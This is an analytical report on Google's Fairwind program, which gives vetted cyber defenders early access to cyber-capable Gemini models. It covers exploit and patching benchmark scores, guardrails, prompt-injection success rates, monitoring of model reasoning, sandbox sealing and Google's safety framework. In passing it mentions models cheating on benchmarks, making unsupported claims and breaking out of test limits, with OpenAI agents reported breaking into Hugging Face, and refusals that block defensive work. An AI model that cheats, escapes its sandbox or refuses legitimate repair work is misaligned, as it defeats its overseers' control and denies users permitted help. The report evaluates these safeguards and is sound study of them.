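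Each user must log in individually, using phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. Ordinary authentication codes are vulnerable because an attacker can collect one through a fake login page and enter it on the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods, such as hardware security keys, tie the login to the genuine site, so an attacker with a fake page gets nothing reusable. Individual logins also prevent a team from sharing one password, which would make it impossible to tell who had asked the model for an exploit.

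Partners must track which employees have access and how they use it. The records can deter employees from scanning somebody else's system, and they help investigators if an exploit turns up where it shouldn't. But because each partner monitors its own staff, tracking offers little protection if the management is dishonest, which is why the background check has to come first.

Finally, partners may not share, redistribute or sell access to the models. Without this rule, one accepted company could pass access on to hundreds of customers Google had never checked. The risk is greatest with security vendors, which already sell protection to other organizations and could easily offer the models as a product.

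### What happens to a partner's code

A defender who uses CodeMender sends Google pieces of its code and a list of the code's weaknesses. Anyone who stole this material could use it to break into the defender's systems, so how long Google keeps it matters a great deal.

For CodeMender in general, Google Cloud stores session data, including fragments of code, for up to seven days so that customers can resume interrupted scans. It then deletes the data automatically, though customers can delete it sooner. CodeMender sends only the files and fragments it needs, along with proposed patches and the results of commands, and never uploads the whole codebase. Google promises not to train its models on the code. It also says that none of its engineers can read customers' data, even to investigate a fault.

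In their announcement, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promised "zero retention of source code data", which is hard to reconcile with storing fragments for up to a week. The seven-day limit is more specific and safer for customers to plan around. It is unclear whether Fairwind partners get the same terms, because Google wrote these for the version of CodeMender available to any Cloud customer.

If the same terms do apply, the rules that stop Google's staff from reading a hospital's code would also stop them from reading the sessions of a partner who was misusing the model. Google could still use automated monitoring, but detecting misuse would depend heavily on the partner's own records, and a week is a short time to discover a careful insider.

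### Who takes part

Google said at the launch that Fairwind had more than 650 partners around the world, compared with about 200 organizations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing after its June expansion and the "small set" that Google itself had described six weeks before. The figures are not quite comparable, because Google DeepMind's page says that "a set of" Fairwind partners get exclusive access to the specialist security models. The others may have only early access to Google's general models, which became a larger part of the program in the autumn. The number of organizations with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber could thus be well below 650.

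Google displayed some of its partners' logos but did not publish a full list. SiliconANGLE names three participants: the data company Snowflake, the security company CrowdStrike, and Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026), an automated news summary and so a weaker source, mentions CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Both security companies had been launch partners in Glasswing, so at least some large firms were getting restricted models from two developers while many smaller organizations had none.

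When Google opened the CodeMender preview to ordinary customers in July, it quoted praise from security staff at Salesforce and the stockbroker Robinhood, and from an engineer at Palo Alto Networks. Robinhood's head of security operations said the tool had found critical vulnerabilities that the company's other AI tools had missed. These comments are about CodeMender with public models, and they do not show that the companies had the Cyber version or had joined Fairwind.

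Constantin noted on the day of the launch that Google had not named the governments, which is the most significant omission. Discretion is reasonable, since a published list might reveal something about a country's defenses, but the public cannot tell whether the program mainly serves the United States and its allies or also reaches poorer countries with weaker cyber agencies. Google also gave no breakdown of the 650 by sector or country, so they could include hundreds of hospitals and power companies or be mostly technology firms that were already good customers.

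Google could have named the sectors and given the total for each without helping attackers much. Those figures would make it easier to judge the program's central claim that the most important defenders get the model first. The number of flaws that partners had repaired would be more informative, because an organization can join and then lack the staff to use what it is given.

Organizations outside Fairwind have some alternatives. Any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender with a public model, by default Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Google planned to add models from other companies later in the year. The V8 result suggests that a good public model can find much of what the specialist model finds, although it may refuse more often. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, has spent $36 million on 35 cyber clinics in the United States, which have given free, hands-on help to more than 1,250 hospitals,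 school districts and local utilities. For an organization with no security team, that help may be more useful than access to a model.

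## 30 September to 28 October 2026: Argon and then Carbon go to selected defenders

Four weeks after opening the Fairwind Program with a small specialist model, Google began using the program to release its flagship models. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, gave Fairwind partners access immediately, and made the model generally available on 13 October. On 28 October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, again giving defenders access first.

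With the flagship models, Argon and Carbon, Fairwind began offering partners early access rather than exclusive access. Google keeps Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted defenders only, but it built Argon and Carbon to sell to programmers, businesses and consumers.

### Argon's 13 days

Google introduced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a post dated 30 September. That evening, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that the rollout had begun and that only Fairwind members and Google's own teams could use the model. Riley put the membership at more than 650 organizations, the same figure Google gave on the program's opening day, so it is not evidence that the program grew in September.

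It is also unclear whether all 650 got Argon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the first recipients as "a select group of trusted cyber defenders", which could mean the whole program or part of it.

*Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the defenders' version lacked the cyber guardrails and that Google's internal teams used the same version. "Guardrail-free" is therefore a little too broad. Partners got the model sooner than everyone else, and their version was less likely to refuse when they asked it to prove that a flaw was real. General release ends their head start, but they may still have a version that refuses less often.

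Google planned to give access next to paying customers of its API, which lets their own software call the model, and to subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid consumer plan. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) noted at the time that Google had given no date.

Meanwhile, Google said it was adjusting the guardrails based on feedback from early testers and strengthening its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red teams inside and outside the company had attacked these safeguards to find weaknesses. Separate monitors followed the model's reasoning and actions and could stop it. Google also said it was taking part in the US government's pre-release testing.

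It is hard to tell how much of this work took place between 30 September and 13 October. By the day of the announcement, the red teams had done some of their testing and the monitors already existed. The adjustments to the guardrails most clearly belong to those 13 days, because they depended on feedback from people who had only just got the model.

On 13 October Google opened Argon to API customers and added it to its paid consumer products. Developers could also use it in AI Studio and Android Studio, two of Google's programming tools. The same day, Google published an account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

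### Google's own teams had the longest head start

Google's security staff used Argon before any outside defender did. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports that Google's cloud security company Wiz used Argon on 19 August to find the php2shell vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. So Wiz had the model at least 42 days before Fairwind partners and 55 days before the public.

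This early use can help organizations that never join Fairwind. Wiz runs a program called Scan for Good, which looks for serious weaknesses in critical public infrastructure and fixes them for free. As part of that program, Argon found a critical vulnerability that exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world. Earlier frontier models had missed it. Zorz points out that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. Withholding the name is sensible while the flaw is open, but we can't tell whether the hospitals are any safer without knowing whether it was patched.

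Google also used Argon for a slower kind of defense, rewriting old C and C++ code in Rust. Many of the worst vulnerabilities come from memory errors in C and C++ programs, and Rust prevents most of these errors. Argon agents were rewriting more than 800,000 lines of Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system. They also replaced 32,000 lines of speed-critical code in the video decoder libgav1. The new decoder ran 2.7 times as fast as an earlier Rust version and produced identical video.

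Removing a whole class of flaws is better than patching them one at a time, but a model has to work for a long time without losing track to do it. Google raised the amount Argon could write in one response from 64,000 tokens to 1 million. Google's larger rewrites were still going through audits, tests and human review when it announced Argon, even though it has more engineers for that work than almost any other defender. A partner with a two-week head start could have begun such a rewrite but not finished it.

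### The Carbon announcement

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Wednesday 28 October. He called it "our strongest model" and emphasized cybersecurity and long tasks (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google's teams had seen it work for days, tracing bugs through large codebases, writing patches and continuing after failed attempts.

Google planned to give Carbon to "a subset of cyber defenders" that week, then gradually add other trusted partners through Fairwind. Developers, businesses and consumers would follow "as soon as possible". *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same order, with feedback and work on the safeguards before the wider release.

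Varun Mohan, who heads Google's programming product Antigravity, also wrote that Fairwind would expand before Antigravity's users got the model. He said this was because of Carbon's skill at finding and patching vulnerabilities. Franzen (2026) observed in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Mohan's post gave no date either.

Reports differ on when the first defenders got access. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, wrote on 29 October that Google had released the model to them. Deutscher had written the day before that it would be available "later this week". If access began on Friday 30 October, the first defenders had the model 11 days before its general release on 10 November, rather than 13. Partners that Google admitted in later steps had less time. One admitted on 5 November, for example, would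 have had five days.

Carbon's announced price was the same as Argon's, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for an introductory period, then twice that.

Fairwind's existing rules on logins, records and permitted teams applied to partners. KIberblick adds that, according to the program's list of common questions, Google offers partners "zero data retention" when they use a model directly as a managed service. CodeMender, by contrast, can store fragments of code for seven days. Zero retention protects partners' code better, but it leaves Google no old sessions to examine if it later suspects misuse.

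### Google's reasons for waiting

Google said it was deliberately cautious with the rollout because it was taking part in the US government's pre-release testing, wanted feedback from the first users, and was still adjusting the guardrails. All three reasons stem from the dual-use problem, which Google DeepMind also acknowledges on the Fairwind page.

The wording of the June order suggests that the government's 30 days with Carbon ended when the first defenders got it. If so, officials could have had the model from about 28 September, two days before Google announced Argon, and their testing would have given Google no reason to keep other customers waiting into November.

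Google's explanation makes more sense if officials were still testing after 28 October, or if Google and the government counted the 30 days back from general release. In the second case, the 30 days would have started on 11 October at the earliest, and officials and defenders would have had Carbon at the same time. Google did not say which happened.

Feedback from defenders is a better reason, but that feedback is limited. Argon's partners used a version without cyber guardrails, so they could not report whether the public guardrails were too strict or too easy to get around. They could show Google what the model did in skilled hands, which requests were normal in security work, and which would be most dangerous coming from a stranger. That would help Google decide what the guardrails should block, while red teams would test whether the guardrails actually block it.

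The unfinished guardrails are the strongest reason for a delay. Google can tighten a filter after release, but that won't undo any exploits people have already written with the model. A filter that is too strict mostly causes annoyance and lost work, and Google can loosen it later.

None of these reasons required Google to announce Carbon on 28 October. It could have given the model to defenders quietly and published the results on the day of general release. By announcing early, Google told the rest of the industry that it had retaken first place in a widely followed ranking, and it gave customers a reason to hold off on buying from a competitor. It also told other defenders that a stronger tool was coming and that they could apply for it. The commercial benefit doesn't make the safety reasons false, but a company can gain from a restricted release even when the restriction does little for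 safety.

### What Google did not disclose

Google was fairly open about the order in which people would get Carbon and much less open about how it had made its decisions.

| Subject | What Google disclosed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| First recipients | "A subset of cyber defenders" | Their names, number, sectors and countries |
| Selection | Fairwind's priorities and background check | Why these defenders came before other partners |
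| Government testing | That Google takes part | What officials tested and what they found |
| End of the restriction | Feedback and more work on guardrails | What result would be good enough |
| General release | "As soon as possible" | The date, and which regions would be included |

The missing names are the easiest omission to defend, but a count by sector would have shown whether the first group consisted of hospitals and power companies or of large security vendors. A hospital would mostly use the model to protect itself, while a vendor could use it to find flaws in software that thousands of its customers use.

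Fairwind's published criteria don't explain the selection, since all the partners had already met them. Google may have chosen the defenders whose software protects the most people, or those that were quickest to set up. US officials may also have had a say in the choice, as they did with partners for other models during the summer. If so, the "subset" may just be the partners that officials had cleared by that week.

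Google's statement establishes only that the company took part in the testing. It does not show whether officials found Carbon safe, found it dangerous, or suggested changes that Google then made. Without revealing any test questions, Google could have removed some of this doubt by saying whether the testers had raised any serious concerns.

The most important gap is that Google did not specify a condition for ending the restriction. It did not name a refusal rate for the guardrails to reach, or a number of vulnerabilities for defenders to patch first. "As soon as possible" left the decision entirely to Google, and nobody outside the company could have told whether it had released Carbon too early.

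Google seems to have planned the general release dates in advance. It announced Argon on Wednesday 30 September and released it generally on Tuesday 13 October, 13 days later. It announced Carbon exactly four weeks after Argon, on 28 October, and released it generally on 10 November, again 13 days later. If the work on the guardrails had set the dates, the two intervals would probably have differed by at least a day or two. However, two cases are not many, and Google may have planned the work to fit the time.

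Google also left out much of what customers need for planning. Franzen notes that it had published no technical report and had not said how large the model was or whether it used a new design. KIberblick adds that Google gave no details about availability in the European Union and did not say how much text the model could handle at once. It advises programming teams to plan around the model they can use today.

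### Who organized what, in the press

Most reporters described the arrangement correctly. Constantin wrote of "a small group of cyber defenders". Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that vetted defenders would get Carbon first through Google's Fairwind Program. Deutscher wrote that Fairwind gives early access to organizations such as internet providers, which use the models to fix flaws in their own systems. Franzen called it "curated" and later, in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026), called it "gated".

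One phrase in the coverage of Argon can easily mislead readers into thinking that the US government runs Fairwind. Riley and Zorz both wrote that Google was taking part in the government's "voluntary process for pre-release model access". Their identical wording probably comes from Google. The phrase refers to the government's access to models for testing, but in a story about defenders who get a model before its release, readers may well take it to mean the defenders' access.

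In the launch post of 2 September, Flynn wrote that "we're launching our Fairwind Program" and listed government agencies among the organizations that would receive Google's tools. An agency can therefore test a model under the government's arrangement and also use it under Google's. The National Security Agency could do both, but Google has not said whether it is a partner.

Some accounts also understate the time between the two models. Deutscher wrote that Carbon arrived two weeks after Google introduced Argon, which is true only if you count from Argon's general release. Google had announced Argon four weeks before Carbon. Fairwind partners had already worked with Argon for those four weeks, so for them Carbon was an upgrade to a tool they knew.

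Some outsiders besides the defenders also had access to Carbon. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had a score for it on the day of the announcement, and Franzen describes the company's tests as independent. Constantin reports that Carbon had also reached fourth place on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for websites built by AI. Such leaderboards usually rely on visitors who compare the work of unnamed models, so some members of the public may have tried Carbon without knowing it. Neither case amounts to a leak, and building a sample website gives an attacker much less than free use of the model would.

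### Whether Carbon was only a modest advance

When Google announced Carbon, anyone with a paid account had been able to use Argon for two weeks. If Carbon was only slightly better than Argon, giving it to defenders first did little to help them or hinder attackers.

There is some evidence for this view. Google reported scores of 68% for Argon and 71% for Carbon on the patching test CWE-bench. Franzen reports that Carbon trailed several rivals on professional tasks in independent tests. It also had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge, meaning it more often gave a false answer when it didn't know the true one. Google released the two models so close together that Carbon could be a refinement of Argon, although the company has not said how it made either.

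Other results point to a larger step. Carbon scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and Argon scored 50. That is a wide gap on an index where the three best models were within two points of each other. Franzen judged that Carbon had improved substantially in coding and knowledge work. Google said Carbon was more than twice as successful as Argon at writing secure code, but outsiders can't repeat the internal test behind this claim. Dent's headline, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* (2026), reflected the more enthusiastic reading.

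"Modest" fits the gain in patching but not the gain in general ability. Patching, the skill that helps defenders most, had improved by only three points, which is slightly awkward for a program that puts it first.

The comparison with Argon also leaves out other models an attacker could use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both already publicly available, scored 58 and 57 on the same index. An attacker without Carbon could use one of these models, which have almost the same general capability, if they could get past its guardrails. Holding Carbon back would give much more protection if Carbon were clearly better than those models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which a general index hardly measures.

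## Carbon's cybersecurity scores and the safeguards under test

Google published scores for Carbon on three public cybersecurity benchmarks: SEC-bench Pro for finding vulnerabilities, ExploitGym for showing that they are exploitable, and CWE-bench for patching them. Carbon came first on all three in Google DeepMind's comparison, by a small margin in finding and patching and a large one in exploitation.

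| Benchmark | Skill | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| CWE-bench | Patching | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

The scores in the three rows are not comparable with one another, because a score's meaning depends on how much the testers tell the model at the start and what they accept as success.

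### SEC-bench Pro: finding a flaw

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 344 real vulnerabilities that people had already reported and fixed. Of these, 103 were in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine; 104 were in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's equivalent; and 137 were in the Linux kernel. An agent receives the old source code, with the flaw still in it, and is told which part of the code to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of crash to expect. It then has 90 minutes to write an input that uses that flaw to crash the software. The instructions forbid fuzzing, so the agent has to work out the answer from the code.

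A crash alone does not prove that the agent found the target flaw. The researchers therefore run each input on the vulnerable version, on a version with that flaw fixed, and on the latest version. A language model then judges from the results whether the target flaw caused the crash. In the researchers' check of this judge, 99.1% of the solutions it accepted were valid, and it accepted 97.2% of all valid solutions. A simpler and widely used rule, which requires a crash before the fix and none after it, rejected 204 of 464 valid solutions. The choice of grading method can therefore change a score by much more than the 4.8 points between Carbon and Argon.

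When scores are this high, failure rates are easier to interpret than success rates. Carbon failed 11.8% of the tasks, about 29% fewer than Argon, which failed 16.6%, and about 19% fewer than GPT-6 Astra, which failed 14.6%. On the full set of 344 flaws, Carbon would miss about 41 and Argon about 57, and each missed flaw stays open for an attacker to find.

The test makes discovery easier than it is in practice. A hospital's security team doesn't know in advance that its software contains a flaw, let alone which type or roughly where. The test also doesn't penalize false alarms, since an agent can submit several inputs and get full credit if one works. In real use, somebody has to sort the true findings from the false ones. Because the original bug reports are public, a model may have been trained on some of them.

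Still, the skill carries over to real discovery at least sometimes. While building and running the test, Lee and colleagues found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one of them.

The test may soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. The best agent in the paper, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 58% of the tasks. Carbon scored 30 percentage points higher, and Google's later Neon model has scored above 90%. GPT-5.5 also did far better on Linux (77%) than on either browser engine (48% and 44%). Google gives only a single figure for Carbon, so readers can't tell whether its results vary in the same way.

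### ExploitGym: turning a flaw into an attack

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can exploit a known flaw rather than find one. The agent is given the source code, a description of a real flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. The 898 tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the authors, but the academic authors designed the benchmark.

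The testers place a new secret value in the target system for each task. An agent can read the value only by breaking in, so submitting it proves that the exploit worked. Two AI judges then review the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the flaw it was given. In a comparison of 58 cases, one judge agreed with human experts in all of them and the other in 56.

This last check lowers the scores considerably. Anthropic's Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks but got credit for only 157, because in the other 69 it broke in through a different flaw. The rule makes sense for a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is, but the score understates what a model could do for an attacker, who can use any way in.

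The main test also overstates the danger in one respect, because it switches off defenses that real systems normally run. When Wang and colleagues switched them back on for the tasks Mythos Preview had solved, its successes fell from 157 to 45. If Google used the main setting, Carbon's 54.8% does not mean it could break into more than half of real systems with a known flaw. The test also leaves out Windows, iOS and Android. Some of the flaws it includes may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

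Even so, progress on this test has been very fast. In the May paper, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks (17%), and Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12 (about 1%). Carbon's score would correspond to about 492 tasks. Google may have allowed more time than the paper's two hours, and Mythos Preview solved more tasks when the researchers gave it six. But all the models in the paper together, including the six-hour runs, solved only 239.

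### CWE-bench: repairing the code

The company Collinear maintains CWE-bench, which is named after the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of types of software flaw. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) describes 250 tasks in eight programming languages. Each task uses a real open-source project with new vulnerabilities inserted. The agent gets the code and a description of what the system does and which threats it faces, but it isn't told what is wrong, where, or how many places need fixing. It has one hour and no internet access.

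This test is the closest of the three to a defender's job. A program attacks the repaired software and then runs the project's normal tests. The patch passes only if every attack fails and everything else still works. The paper gives the example of a file server that lets outsiders read files they should not see. An attacker needs only one place where this works, so a defender has to fix all of them, and cannot do it by turning off downloads.

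A patch can pass such tests and still be poor. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reports that newer models are increasingly good at suppressing the symptoms of a flaw, but often fail tests written by the software's own developers. It also found that scores depend heavily on prompts, tools, permissions and time limits. Collinear's team tried to avoid these problems by adding variants of each attack and reviewing every task by hand. But the flaws it inserted may differ from programmers' accidental mistakes, and the tasks cover only about a fifth of the catalog. The score also does not show whether a maintainer would accept the patch, or how long the review would take.

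The paper covers eleven models, including Argon but not Carbon. It gives Argon 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 64.2%, while Google's table gives both 68.0%. Google probably used an earlier version of the test, since its later table for Neon refers to "CWE-Bench v2". The two scores for Argon differ by three points, as much as Carbon's lead over Argon.

The choice of tasks matters about as much. Argon solved 67.8% of the 100 tasks Collinear has made public and 63.2% of the 150 it keeps private. Carbon may well be somewhat better than Argon at patching, but a three-point gain is weak evidence of that.

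Defenders can also get much of this ability elsewhere. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 57.6% of the tasks at about 4 cents per attempt, versus $3.70 for Argon. Given four attempts per task, it produced at least one correct patch for 73.6% of them, more than Argon solved in a single attempt. A defender would need good tests to tell which patches were correct, but would not need to belong to an access program.

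### Why the gain in exploitation matters most

Carbon scored 12.8 points higher than Argon in exploitation, 4.8 higher in finding and 3.0 higher in patching. It exploited 30% more flaws than Argon and found 6% more. Successes are a better measure than failures for a decision about restricting the model, because each success is a flaw that somebody could use in an attack. Measured by failures, Carbon improved more in finding, where it failed 29% less often than Argon, than in exploitation, where it failed 22% less often.

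Exploitation is also the skill that attackers most need and defenders can most easily do without. An attacker gains nothing from a flaw they cannot exploit, but defenders can write and install a patch without an exploit.

ExploitGym starts from a known flaw, roughly as an attacker would after reading about a newly patched vulnerability and looking for systems that still lack the patch. Real attackers may have less to start from, as they will not always have an input that triggers the flaw. But they have plenty of targets, because installing patches is one of the slowest parts of defense. A model that writes exploits more reliably makes that delay more dangerous, even if it finds no new flaws.

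The rival model GPT-6 Astra was already public and scored only 2.8 points below Carbon on SEC-bench Pro, so holding Carbon back did little to limit who could find flaws. On ExploitGym, Astra trailed Carbon by 12.4 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 was further behind at 34.5%. Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 on ExploitGym is not reflected in their overall scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which were 59 and 58.

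Google DeepMind's table does not show how the testers set up each rival. A model that refuses an exploitation task gets no credit for it, so some of Carbon's lead could come from its rivals' refusals rather than their lack of skill. Wang and colleagues had special access that switched off the outer filters for their tests, but still recorded 36 refusals from GPT-5.4, and these came from the model's training.

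### What scores without guardrails show

According to KIberblick, Google measured all three scores without the safeguards it adds to the finished product. The scores therefore reflect Carbon's abilities and don't show how much of them an ordinary customer can use.

These scores are the right measure for deciding who should have the model, because Google has to assume that some attackers will get past the guardrails, and the scores indicate how much those attackers would gain. The scores may also be a fair guide to what the first defenders could do. The first defenders given Argon used a version without the cyber guardrails, and if Carbon's did too, they had something close to the model that Google tested.

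The scores are much weaker evidence about the public version. In ExploitGym, for example, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's filters off. With the default filters on and ordinary prompts, the filters blocked every attempt, nearly nine in ten of them before the agent had taken any action. Wang and colleagues did not try to disguise their requests in that test, so it doesn't show how well the filters hold up against a determined attacker. Carbon's guardrails might be stronger or weaker than OpenAI's.

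Guardrails can also lower a model's score on defensive work. CWE-bench counts a refusal as a failure, even when the agent was only trying to repair code. If Collinear tested Argon with its normal filters and Google tested it without them, refusals could explain part of the three-point difference between their results.

Guardrails can also prevent outside researchers from checking a model's capabilities. Lee and colleagues used the older Claude Opus 4.6 because guardrails blocked newer Claude models in the service they used. Google had used the same model in its July test on V8. A researcher with the public version of Carbon might likewise be unable to repeat Google's exploitation result, and could not tell from the refusals whether the result was correct. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an AI-assisted news article, lists outside replication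 with the product's guardrails on as one thing that would change its assessment. Such a test would be useful, but it would measure the guardrails at least as much as the model.

### The safeguards

Google DeepMind's page on Gemini 4 describes four kinds of safeguard. Most of the text refers to Argon by name, and none of it mentions Carbon. Google probably kept these protections in Carbon, a stronger model that came two weeks later, but they may work less well on it than on Argon.

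**Refusing harmful requests.** Google trained Argon to refuse harmful requests while still helping with legitimate dual-use research. The page gives no refusal rate, whereas OpenAI published the share of adversarial prompts that GPT-6 Astra refused, so outsiders can at least debate that figure. Of the four safeguards, this one matters most to the decision to release Carbon to everyone, and Google offers the least evidence for it on the page.

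**Resisting prompt injection.** Google reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, instructions hidden in the material a model reads succeeded 0.0% of the time against Carbon and 0.7% of the time against Argon. Even 0.7% is a problem for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted material. An attacker who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 0.7% chance of success, would succeed at least once about half the time.

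The new figure is an improvement, but it does not prove Carbon is immune. If the test had 1,000 attacks and all of them failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Attackers will also invent methods the benchmark does not include. KIberblick sensibly advises readers who build their own agents to keep their other protections.

**Monitoring reasoning and actions.** Google presents the monitors that follow Argon's reasoning and actions as protection against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing something its developers and users did not intend. Monitoring matters most for long tasks, since an agent that works for days on a large codebase takes many steps that no person reads. Monitoring the reasoning helps only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

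Google says it is isolating and sealing its sandboxes before high-risk training or evaluations, and describes this work as still in progress. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, which shows why such isolation is needed. In a test like ExploitGym, a model has to try to break out of the limits around it, so testers need to make sure it can reach only the target. Sealing the sandboxes protects outsiders before a model's release, when customer guardrails are irrelevant.

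KIberblick also lists several claims Google made about Carbon's own behavior. According to Google, Carbon never cheated successfully on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and made unsupported claims about half as often as Argon. Google also reported that alerts for serious misbehavior inside the company fell by almost 80%. The drop is encouraging, but it could mean either that Carbon behaves better or that the monitors miss more of what it does.

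### Google's threshold for dangerous cyber ability

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets "critical capability levels" for several risks, which Google uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need special treatment. A model reaches the cyber level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition contains no benchmark score, so a model could do very well on ExploitGym without reaching the level if Google judged that the most damaging attacks were limited by something other than writing exploits.

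An alert threshold below the critical level serves as an early warning. When a model crosses it, Google looks more closely at how near the model is to the critical level. If the model has reached that level, Google must develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must then agree before Google releases the model externally.

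Two of the factors in that decision, the scale of the release and the capabilities of competing public models, apply directly to Carbon. Google considers a small, private release potentially much less risky than a public one. It also reasons that its own release adds little risk if a public rival is equally capable and less well protected. By that logic, Carbon's narrow lead in finding flaws is of little concern, but its 12-point lead in exploitation calls for stronger safeguards.

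Under the framework, Google normally assesses a new frontier model against the critical levels before any external release. It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the remaining risk. Google could therefore have given Carbon to its first defenders before finishing the assessment, and completed it during the 13 days before general release. It is unclear whether Google did this, or whether a "subset" of a program with 650 partners would count as a few testers.

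Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, met the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The result is a year old, and Google's models have since improved so much at exploitation that it cannot be used to judge Carbon's level.

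### Which claims outsiders can check

Google documented Argon more fully than Carbon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, filters, monitoring after launch, cyber misuse and independent external testing. It also lists the Fairwind Program as a safeguard, under "Trusted Access", so Google treats choosing its users as a safety measure. Argon's general release on 13 October also came with a model card, a shorter summary of how Google built and tested the model. In late November, nearly two weeks after Carbon's general release, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed Argon's card but none for Carbon.

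The best public evidence on any of the three cyber skills is for Argon's patching. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran the test themselves and released the 100 public tasks, the checking programs and a record of all 4,400 attempts by the eleven models, so anyone can look up a patch that Argon wrote and see why it passed or failed. Collinear also offers to test other models on its private tasks, so Google or an outside group could have Carbon tested the same way.

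Carbon's own cyber scores rest on weaker evidence. Outsiders designed the tests and published the methods, so we know what the scores are supposed to measure. But the scores come from Google, and the table doesn't include time limits, the number of attempts or details of how Google set up the model. The same applies to the prompt injection result, which uses Gray Swan's benchmark but was published by Google.

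The claims about Carbon's use inside Google are the hardest to check. They include the fall in misbehavior alerts and the Chrome team's report, repeated by The Culled Criterion, of a tenfold improvement in high-quality patches over an unnamed rival's model. These claims may well be true, and Chrome's engineers are good judges of patches to Chrome. But an outsider would need Google's code, its monitoring records and the rival's name to test the claims, and general release provides none of these.

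## From 10 November 2026: Carbon's general release and what stayed restricted

Google put Carbon on general release on Tuesday 10 November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". All the standard routes required payment. Google still restricted some security models to Fairwind partners.

### Who could use Carbon, and at what price

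Consumers needed a Google AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States, to use Carbon. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers could choose Carbon in the Gemini app, in Antigravity and in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. In AI Mode, Google limited Carbon to adults with personal Google accounts in supported countries and capped their daily use. Developers paid by the token through the API, and businesses could select Carbon in Gemini for Business. Google gave no date for bringing Carbon to cheaper plans, although it already offered Argon on one of them, AI Pro.

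Academic and independent scientists may be able to avoid the fee by applying to Google DeepMind for six free months of the highest usage tier in Antigravity, one of the products in which Ultra subscribers get Carbon.

Carbon's introductory API prices were set to double on 1 December. *Google Opens Gemini 4 Carbon to Ultra Subscribers and Developers* (Qureshi, 2026) adds that Google took 95% off the price of cached input, which is text the model already processed in an earlier request. This discount suits defenders, who often ask many questions about the same code.

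Carbon is still an expensive way to scan code repeatedly. It uses more tokens than Argon because it explores problems further and checks its own work. At the December rates, each token also costs a little over five times as much as a Gemini 3.8 Flash token. Google continued to recommend Argon for most coding. Carbon makes more sense for bugs that span several parts of an application, where a cheaper model might miss the connection.

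The fee does little to keep out serious attackers. A criminal group can easily afford $100 a month, or pay with a stolen card. Payment gives Google an account to suspend and some records to give investigators, but these help mostly after the misuse has happened.

### What changed in the guardrails

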